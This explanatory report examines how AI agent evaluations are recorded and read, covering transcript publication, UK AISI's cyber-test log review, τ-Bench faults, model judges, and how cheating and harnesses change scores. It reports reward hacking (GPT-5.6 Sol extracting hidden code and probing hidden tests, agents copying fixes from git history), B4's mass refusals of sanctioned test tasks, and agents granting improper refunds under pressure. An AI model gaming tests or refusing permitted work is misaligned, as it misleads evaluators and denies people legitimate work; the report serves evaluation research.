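| Metrics | Logbook and loss curve | Live | Not listed | Training logs |
| Failed runs | In the logbook | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Episode transcripts | None to publish | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Checkpoints | Final weights, for researchers | Yes | Final weights | Thousands |

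The row for transcripts is the most important one for agents. Marin publishes its failures, its predictions and its arguments about what went wrong, but an outsider still couldn't use its standard releases to check whether a model earned a particular reward legitimately. These projects' disclosure practices come from training on text, which produces no episodes to publish, so the lack of transcripts doesn't seem to be an attempt to hide anything.

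### Public release or vetted access

The best argument for public release is that outsiders can choose their own questions. Nobody at Marin asked for Soldaini's suggestion, and a reviewer with a fixed list of things to check might never have made it. Public records also let people check a reviewer's work. Without them, if a reviewer chosen by the developer reports no problems with a run, everyone else has to trust both the reviewer and the developer.

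However, transcripts are riskier to publish than loss curves. They contain the tasks and often the answers, and both can end up in the next model's training data. This happens easily. Marin's GSM8K leak, for example, survived in an old copy after the team had fixed the code. Once a benchmark's answers have spread across the internet, its creators can't withdraw them.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. OpenAI recently published internal figures on how well its base models predict text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but argued that shared safety measures were more urgent. A company that hesitates over a single graph is unlikely to publish the transcripts from environments it spent millions of dollars building. Some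 of this reluctance is reasonable, but companies can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results.

Transcripts can also contain personal data, such as names in an email inbox an agent searched or passwords it found in a code folder.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to address all of these worries in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a paper mainly about reading test transcripts. Developers would remove identifying details from the transcripts and let independent evaluators read them under controlled conditions. Kirgis and colleagues want this to become the default for the evaluations behind a model release, so that a developer who shares nothing has to explain why.

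Redacted information can still be revealed by a related document. In the OPT logbook, Meta's engineers referred to their cloud provider only as "CSP" or "cloud", but a related logbook used the same tools with "azure" in their names. *opt 175b* compared the two logbooks and identified the provider as Microsoft. Someone who redacts transcripts one at a time could easily expose a person's name in the same way.

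Redacting too much, on the other hand, can hide evidence of cheating. Suppose an agent opens a file that contains the grader's answers, and the developer removes all file paths from the transcript for security. The transcript then shows only that the agent read a file and solved the task. Evaluators therefore need to see the original text of at least a sample of episodes that they choose themselves.

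The usefulness of gated access also depends on who controls it. A developer that picks the reviewers, limits what they can see and approves what they publish has given up very little control. For gated access to substitute for publication, reviewers should be able to publish their conclusions without permission. They also need a way to confirm that nobody altered the files before the review.

A developer can publish some parts of the record and restrict access to others. Run manifests, training curves and a list of failed runs contain few test answers and little personal data, so there is a strong case for publishing them. Transcripts are better suited to gated access. The per-episode rows fall in between. They take up little space and would let anyone recalculate the averages and look for crashes or suspicious scores. If the task names gave away too much, a developer could replace them with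 codes. None of the four projects lists a file of these rows among its releases, though adding one would probably be the easiest improvement any of them could make.

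## Reading evaluation transcripts: the UK AI Security Institute and τ-Bench Airline

Transcripts from tests are easier to get than those from training. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to give independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts, and they note that several benchmarks have begun releasing logs with their scores. One is SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software. Researchers who read such logs have found agents that scored zero because they refused to try, and tasks where correct work was marked wrong.

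### What an evaluation log holds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, develops an open-source harness called Inspect. Every Inspect run writes a log, even if it crashes or someone stops it partway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* lists the contents, and the main parts are these:

| Part of the log | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Status | Whether the run finished, failed or stopped early |
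| Settings | The task, the model, the time and the options for generating text |
| Samples | For each attempt: the input, messages, tool calls, output, target answer and score |
| Results | Aggregate metrics calculated from the scores |
| Usage | The number of tokens the model read and wrote |
| Errors | The error message and the place in the code where the run failed |

A single Inspect log file holds everything from the run manifest to the transcripts. A reader can load the settings and overall results first, then a short summary of each sample, and open a full transcript only when something looks odd. Recent versions of Inspect store each repeated message only once and compress the result, which makes logs for typical agent benchmarks about a tenth of their former size.

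Inspect also keeps a history of corrected scores. If a reviewer finds a bug in the grader and changes a score, the log keeps the original value next to the new one and can record who made the change and why. This suits developers who regrade episodes, as Du and colleagues did. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. Someone could edit a score directly in the file without adding to the history, so an auditor would still want a checksum stored elsewhere.

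Even a complete log may not identify the model, so TRACE, the framework from *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, stores both the name the researcher requests and the name the provider reports. Suppose a researcher requests the same model on Monday and Thursday, but the provider reports a newer version on Thursday. If the log stored only the requested name, the researcher would unknowingly combine results from two models. The reported name alone wouldn't let anyone check whether the provider supplied the requested model.

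Matching model names also don't prove that two runs used the same model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Services that resell access to many models can also supply copies compressed to different degrees under one name. TRACE can limit the effect on an experiment's results by running the conditions in random order, so that an unannounced change is unlikely to affect only one of them.

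TRACE's record of the model's input also includes text the user never sees. In one experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. In some trials, the harness added a hidden sentence saying the user liked a certain publisher. The share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. Someone who had only the questions and answers could not explain the difference.

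### The review of 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a review of transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. Nine models each tried 71 tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. The institute calls one developer's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest. In each task, the agent had to break into a system or program and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent could submit any number of guesses, and an attempt ended when it submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

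The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The researchers wanted to know whether figures like this reflected what the models could do. They first read failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a bug or a lack of effort. They then counted the messages and tool calls in all 6,390 transcripts, searched for particular phrases, and had another language model, GPT-4.1, label individual messages in a small subset.

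| Problem | Model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| Outright refusal | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| Warning that the request broke the developer's usage policy | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Message with no tool call | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |
| Claiming that the task was impossible, or asking the user for help | B1, B2, B3 | 20% to 60% of messages, on ten unsolved tasks |

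The tools seem to have worked. Every model managed to call each of them, and very few calls failed because of formatting errors. But some models stopped using them. Whenever a model wrote a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue, and these reminders used up tokens and cluttered the input. The institute thinks different instructions might have helped.

B4 often used a tool to refuse. Because it called a tool in nearly every message, it would have looked healthy to anyone who checked only its rate of tool calls. About 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages. In these, 95% of B4's own messages were apologies for not complying, which it typically entered in the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of 85 per attempt.

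The institute didn't run the tests again with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how much they lowered the scores. For B4, the effect depends partly on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If they were spread evenly, B4 still made about seven real attempts at each task. A task that it could solve one time in five would then have a 79% chance of at least one success, compared with 89% for ten real attempts. If B4 instead refused every attempt at certain tasks, it never tried about 21 of the 71, and its score doesn't measure its ability on them. The logs already contain the refusals for each task, so the institute could easily check which case is closer. It would need a new run to find out whether B4 would have solved the tasks it refused.

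In a safety test, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Someone who mistakes B4's refusals for a lack of skill may conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, when it might have tried if the request had been worded differently.

The phrase search that found the refusals costs almost nothing to run, but labelling with a language model is more expensive. The institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for a single statement, or 33p each. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though successful attempts are shorter and would cost less.

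### Measuring consistency on τ-Bench Airline

τ-Bench Airline, from the company Sierra, tests agents as customer service staff for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up bookings in a database and changes them, and is supposed to follow a written policy. There are 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all used the same simple scaffold.

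An airline needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. The usual score on this benchmark is therefore pass^k, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If an agent tries task *i* a total of *nᵢ* times and succeeds *cᵢ* times, then over *T* tasks

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*nᵢ*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at one task, and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 126 of them leave out the failure. The score for that task is 126/252, or 0.5.

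The institute's cybersecurity figures use a very different measure, usually written pass@k, which asks whether the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. The two measures can make the same agent look reliable or nearly useless:

| Successes in 10 attempts | All of 5 succeed (pass^5) | At least 1 of 5 succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 8.3% | 100% |
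| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Each measure suits its purpose, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a "pass" on a dashboard is almost meaningless without the name of the measure.

### Faults in half the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that the more capable agents were more likely to fail. When stronger agents do worse than weaker ones, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric, a set of rules for judging a transcript. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied it to failed runs. They checked whether the agent had followed the airline's policy and the customer's instructions, and if so, whether a flaw in the task explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50:

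| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price |

Across the 13 models, mean pass^5 was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the full benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

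The second figure, however, covers only 25 of the 50 tasks. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to passing 10.4 of them, and 40.0% on 25 is equivalent to passing 10. The agents had therefore passed the equivalent of only 0.4 of the 25 faulty tasks, an average score of about 1.6%. The mean rose because it no longer included these tasks, which the agents nearly always failed. Their performance on the other 25 hadn't changed.

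Leaving out 25 very hard but sound tasks would have raised the mean in the same way, so the rise is not evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty. The case for excluding them depends on the fault described for each one. To measure the capability that the benchmark had hidden, someone would have to repair the tasks and run the agents again. If the agents still failed all the repaired tasks, their score on the full benchmark would be 20%. If they passed them as often as the other tasks, it would be 40%, and if they passed them all, it would be 70%. The claim about hidden capability assumes a score close to 40%.

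The rubric also covered only failed runs, so it could identify tasks that marked good work as wrong but not those that marked bad work as right. If any of the latter remain among the 25, the 40.0% is too high.

A team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks by hand, which Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. This is good evidence that about half the benchmark was faulty, though the two teams disagreed about nine tasks despite checking carefully. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known faults in each benchmark, which could have saved them a good deal of work.

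### Similar scores, different responses to pressure

Real airline customers will try to talk an agent into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to do this. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to search for cases where the agent gave an improper credit, refund or upgrade after the customer pressed for an exception, for example by offering a justification or asking again after a refusal.

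Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company that compared only their scores would have no reason to expect this difference. The benchmark counts an improper refund and a harmless misunderstanding as one failure each, but the refund costs the company money, and customers may learn to ask for one.

This measure of persuasion leaves out policy violations, such as granting a forbidden refund, that happen before the customer has asked for an exception or offered a justification. An agent could therefore look resistant to persuasion because it breaks policy before the customer tries to persuade it. Kirgis and colleagues also compare their model judges with human reviewers on faulty tasks but not on persuasion, and 13 tasks is a small sample. Still, a fourfold difference is large enough to be worth testing before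 deployment.

### Three threats to a score and four principles for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues group the problems they found in logs and published reports into three kinds.

Threats to internal validity make a score a poor measure of the agent's ability. B4's refusals and τ-Bench's faulty tasks made scores too low. Cheating and leaked information make them too high, though the effect of cheating depends on how the evaluator counts it. Kapoor and colleagues found a clear case of leaked information in τ-Bench. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. One scaffold in the official τ-Bench repository gave the agent a few worked examples, and some of these were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they analysed the logs after the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their results. Anyone who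 had used it and looked only at the scores could easily have attributed the inflated results to the model's ability.

Threats to external validity arise when the ability is real but doesn't carry over to practical use. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, often because of poor code quality. The persuasion result is another example.

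The third kind concerns safety, where an agent takes harmful actions that its good score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy violation.

They then give four principles for reading logs:

1. Decide which kind of threat to look for. Someone searching for deleted databases needs to miss as few cases as possible, and can check false alarms by hand. Someone estimating how common a behaviour is needs to limit both kinds of error.
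2. Check that the log contains what the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing the instructions it received.
3. Write a rubric, refine it on example transcripts, and compare the labels it produces with human judgments on transcripts that played no part in writing it.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating hasn't inflated the score.

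The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives similar advice and adds that subjective questions may need several human annotators.

Another part of the fourth principle is not to claim that a behaviour causes success without an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which recovered from an error during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Errors may be easier to correct on easy tasks, so this finding doesn't show that training agents to correct themselves would raise their scores.

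The τ-Bench study doesn't fully follow its own principles. Because the researchers didn't apply the rubric to successful runs, they couldn't compare how often task faults affected successes and failures, as their fourth principle requires. They also don't describe a separate set of transcripts for testing the rubric, though setting one aside would have been hard with only 50 tasks.

### Whether outcomes are enough

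Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections, including that evaluators should build better benchmarks rather than read logs. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent might find, especially on long tasks.

This is convincing for shortcuts but less so for their own case study, where most of the faults were ordinary mistakes. A careful tester could have found the broken upgrade tool without any agent's transcript. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes an automated audit of another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench. One model found 83.3% of the faults without transcripts and 91.7% with them. Most of those faults were therefore visible in the benchmark's own files, and the transcripts exposed about half of the rest. The objection is right that many faults should never reach a published benchmark,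 but reading logs is one way to keep them out, and it makes most sense during a trial run before release, when faults are easier to fix.

Another objection is that only outcomes matter, since an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still reached it, and separate tests can cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so an evaluator has to ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or environment.

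This reply understates the objection, because many of the harms they describe are outcomes. An improper refund is recorded in the airline's database, and a deleted code branch is missing afterwards. A grader could check for both without anyone reading the agent's messages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. A better grader could fix that by giving the leak a much lower score.

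But some differences between agents don't show in the final result. An agent that fixes a bug and an agent that copies the fix from the project's later history may submit identical code, but only the first is likely to manage on a new bug, where there is no fix to copy. Similarly, an agent can score zero because it refused the task or because it couldn't do it. A customer who wants a working agent may not care why B4 failed, but a government deciding whether B4 is dangerous needs to know. Outcomes can be enough for someone who will use the agent on the same kind of task under the same conditions, provided the grader checks for side effects, but they aren't enough to predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

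### How accurate model judges are

The remaining objection is that reading logs at scale requires language models, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is more valuable and less expensive than doing additional runs.

Mohl and colleagues tested how well such judges work. They wrote instructions for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to detect four kinds of benchmark fault, then compared the models' results with human grades for 742 transcripts. People had graded a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, so the researchers adjusted the results to represent the whole set.

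| Fault | Judge | Share of faults it found | Share of its flags that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 82% |
| Agent had access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 86% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% | 93% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% | 84% |
| Answer easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% | 87% |
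| Answer easy to guess | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% | 83% |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 88% |
| Broken tool | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 87% |

The accuracy column is the least useful, and readers learn very little about a model judge from a report that gives only its accuracy. GPT-5.4 was 88% accurate on broken tools, yet about five out of six of its flags were wrong. Broken tools were rare, so a program that never flagged anything would probably have been more than 90% accurate.

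Some mistakes came from misreading a benchmark's purpose. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and they have to install missing software as part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing software as a broken tool. On a successor to τ-Bench, it treated the customer's messages as information the agent shouldn't have had. Sonnet 4.6 didn't make this mistake, though it had the same instructions.

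When the judges were right, they found things the score couldn't show. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting chart. It read the labels in the chart's code and never ran the programs. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the run, and a human reviewer agreed that the fault affected the result.

A rubric written for a single benchmark seems to do better. In the τ-Bench study, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 96% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, and 73% of its flags were right. GPT-5 flagged 92%, and 66% of its flags were right. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had seen the models' flags before they checked the tasks by hand. The human graders in the study by Mohl and colleagues had also seen the models' verdicts.

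Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. The Amazon team agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40 and with the Amazon team on 41, about as often as the two teams agreed with each other. But it flagged 33 tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 and the Amazon team flagged 24, so relying on the model alone would have removed several tasks that both teams thought were sound.

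Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $1.84 per attempt to run their agents. The institute's 33p per transcript for checking one statement is well below that, but checking ten would cost more than the average run. The comparison is rough because the tests were very different, but it suggests that reading logs is cheap for someone with a few specific questions and much less so for someone who wants to look for everything.

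Model judges are therefore most useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. Their raw flag rates are poor estimates of how common a fault is. The judges can help show that a fault is rare, but this takes many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who detects 80% of faults would have to read about 75 transcripts and find no faults to conclude that fewer than 5% contain the fault. A model that detects half the faults would need about 120. If it also wrongly flags one sound transcript in ten, people would have to check about 12 false alarms by hand, even if the benchmark has no faults.

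## One model, several benchmark scores: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

How an evaluator counts cheating found in a transcript can change a score more than a new model would. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest. The software around the model can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for a newer OpenAI model on one benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because either organisation made a mistake. A reader who sees only one of them on a dashboard can't tell what it measures.

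### What a 50% time horizon measures

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that the time horizon isn't how long the agent can keep running. An agent may finish a task that takes a person ten hours in much less time.

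The method fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's estimated chance of success is

*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. For a strong agent, the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, because those are the only ones it often fails.

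### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

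| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its earlier estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was much more precise, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the usual rule, and almost 900 times the bottom if METR leaves out the cheating runs.

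An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at half-hour tasks and ten at eight-hour tasks. On the short tasks, it passes eight honestly, fails one and cheats on one. On the long tasks, it passes one honestly, fails three and cheats on six. The grader accepts all the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Half-hour tasks passed | Eight-hour tasks passed | All tasks passed | Time horizon |
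|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1.5 hours |
| Drop the runs | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3.1 hours |
| Count as success | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 46 hours |

The overall pass rate less than doubles, but the time horizon grows about thirtyfold. When cheating counts as success, the agent still passes 70% of the longest tasks, so the curve reaches 50% only at a task length that nobody tested. Sol's 270-hour figure is likewise extrapolated beyond the tested lengths.

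Dropping the cheating runs changes the mix of tasks. In the example, it removes six long runs and one short run. If both lengths had equal weight, the pass rate would be 57% rather than 69%. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are also the ones it found easiest. For Sol, this rule left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

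METR's usual rule is probably the best default, because a run in which the agent broke the rules doesn't show that it could have succeeded by following them. But it might have, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The confidence interval describes only how much the estimate might vary under one rule, so someone who prefers another rule needs another interval.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of its evidence came from Sol's developer. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

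OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the review was to check for confidential information, and the review did not change its conclusions. However, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A dashboard could accurately label this result "third-party", but a careful reader would want to know about the review.

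### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Agents have to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and their scores depend on how many actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing the history with a summary (compaction).

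OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large gap when it tested Astra.

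| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each headline score is the best of six, and the two come from different effort settings. The effort setting changes the score a lot on the Standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter, where differences of a point or two may be noise. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize paid roughly $17,000 to $23,500 per test with it, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

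The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It still puts some models at a disadvantage, since a model trained to keep its reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The Provider Adapter score measures Astra together with OpenAI's software for managing its memory. This is closer to what a customer would use, but it is a poor basis for ranking Astra against a model tested without such software.

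The higher score also comes with a less complete record. Anyone with the transcript from the Standard harness can read the notes Astra carried forward, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves on the Provider Adapter. An auditor would therefore find it harder to work out why Astra made a particular move there.

People soon quoted the scores without their harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. That result came from the Provider Adapter, but the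 quotation doesn't mention the harness.

### SWE-bench issue 465

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a copy of a software project as it was just before its developers fixed a bug. In some copies, the agent could use Git, which stores a project's history, to read later versions of the code, including the fix.

In September 2025, researchers reported this on GitHub as issue 465, with examples from agents' transcripts. In one, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on an old version of pytest, a testing tool for Python. It searched the project's history, found that a later version had fixed the bug, and copied the fix.

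The evidence was already available. SWE-bench keeps official leaderboard submissions in a public repository, and people could download the transcripts from cloud storage. Members of the SWE-bench team had read many of them without noticing the problem, and they thought only recent models had begun to exploit it. One member said it affected a tiny fraction of runs, but the team had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check the existing transcripts.

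The team released new containers (the packaged environments agents work in) without the later history. It also began building a website for browsing and searching the transcripts. Releasing new containers doesn't correct scores from the old ones, so each score's record should include the container version.

The same leak turned up in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports it in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the code for removing later history had worked only on Python projects. Once that history was properly removed, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, the equivalent of 24 tasks, and Kimi 2.6's fell by 5.0.

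*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the same fault in SWE-Bench-Pro, where cleaning the containers lowered Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. Opus had used the "git show" command to open the fix in only 4.67% of the tasks. Those tasks can't account for the whole 6.87-point fall, so Opus may also have found fixes in other ways, or part of the fall may be chance. Searching the transcripts for that command could therefore underestimate the problem.

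Evaluators also define cheating differently. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two Git commands, "git log" and "git show". If an agent's settings can't block them, a successful run counts as a failure whenever either command appears in its transcript. This rule is easy to apply, but it can fail honest runs, because programmers often read a project's history to understand a bug. Two evaluators could both report that they count cheating as failure and still give the same set of runs different scores.

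### The fields a score needs

Each of these disagreements comes from a detail that someone could have recorded with the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format for such details and a public collection of results. In the table, "optional" means that a record can omit the item.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | In Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and test set | Some SWE-bench containers included the fixes | Dataset source required |
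| Model identifier | Providers can change a model and keep its name | Required |
| Scaffold | It can raise one model's score and lower another's | Optional |
| Harness and version | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% | Required |
| Budget | Astra's Standard score depended on its reasoning effort | Optional |
| Attempts | One success in five is much easier than five in five | Optional |
| Exclusions | Dropping runs raised Sol's estimate to 71 hours | No main field |
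| Treatment of cheating | Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours or over 270 | No main field |
| Interval | Sol's 11.3 hours could plausibly be 5 or 40 | Optional |
| Who ran it | OpenAI could review METR's post | Source details required |
| Link to transcripts | People found the SWE-bench leak by reading them | Optional, with a checksum |

The choice of harness affected benchmark scores well before agents. Batzner and colleagues report that LLaMA 65B, an older language model, scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with one harness and 48.8 with another. They keep conflicting results like these as separate records in their collection. They also report that on the hard version of CORE-Bench, switching from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one of two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and lowered the other's. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of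 points therefore can't correct for a scaffold.

Every Eval Ever has fields for most of the items on the list, but not for exclusions or cheating. This is a serious gap for agents, because Sol's three estimates could appear as three valid records with nothing in the main fields to explain why they differ. Contributors can explain the difference in a field for additional details, but software can't easily compare free text. It would be better to record how many runs passed without cheating, failed without cheating, or cheated, along with the definition of cheating. Readers could then calculate a pass rate under whichever rule they prefer. For a time horizon, they would need these counts for each task.

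Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, suggest labels that would suit such a record. Their system gives each run one of four verdicts:

- "Checked" means that the run stayed within the rules the system can check.
- "VectorExposed" means that the task offered a way to cheat but the agent didn't use it.
- "AgentViolation" means that the agent used it.
- "Inconclusive" means that there isn't enough evidence to decide.

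A transcript is not enough to decide between these verdicts because it usually leaves out facts such as how the harness assembled the grader's input. Zheng and colleagues report 96% accuracy at distinguishing runs where the agent only had an opportunity to cheat from runs where it used one, compared with 36% for a detector that had only transcripts. They tested the system on runs they built themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

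### What records and leaderboards show now

Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, which IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* defends as a way to keep valuable data in the system. This is sensible, since a strict format would exclude most existing results. But a field is useful only if people fill it in. Batzner and colleagues found that every record names the model, but averaged over 31 reporting formats, only 27% name the service that ran it and only 23% give the limit on output length.

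In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, no results included the evaluation plan or its limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none.

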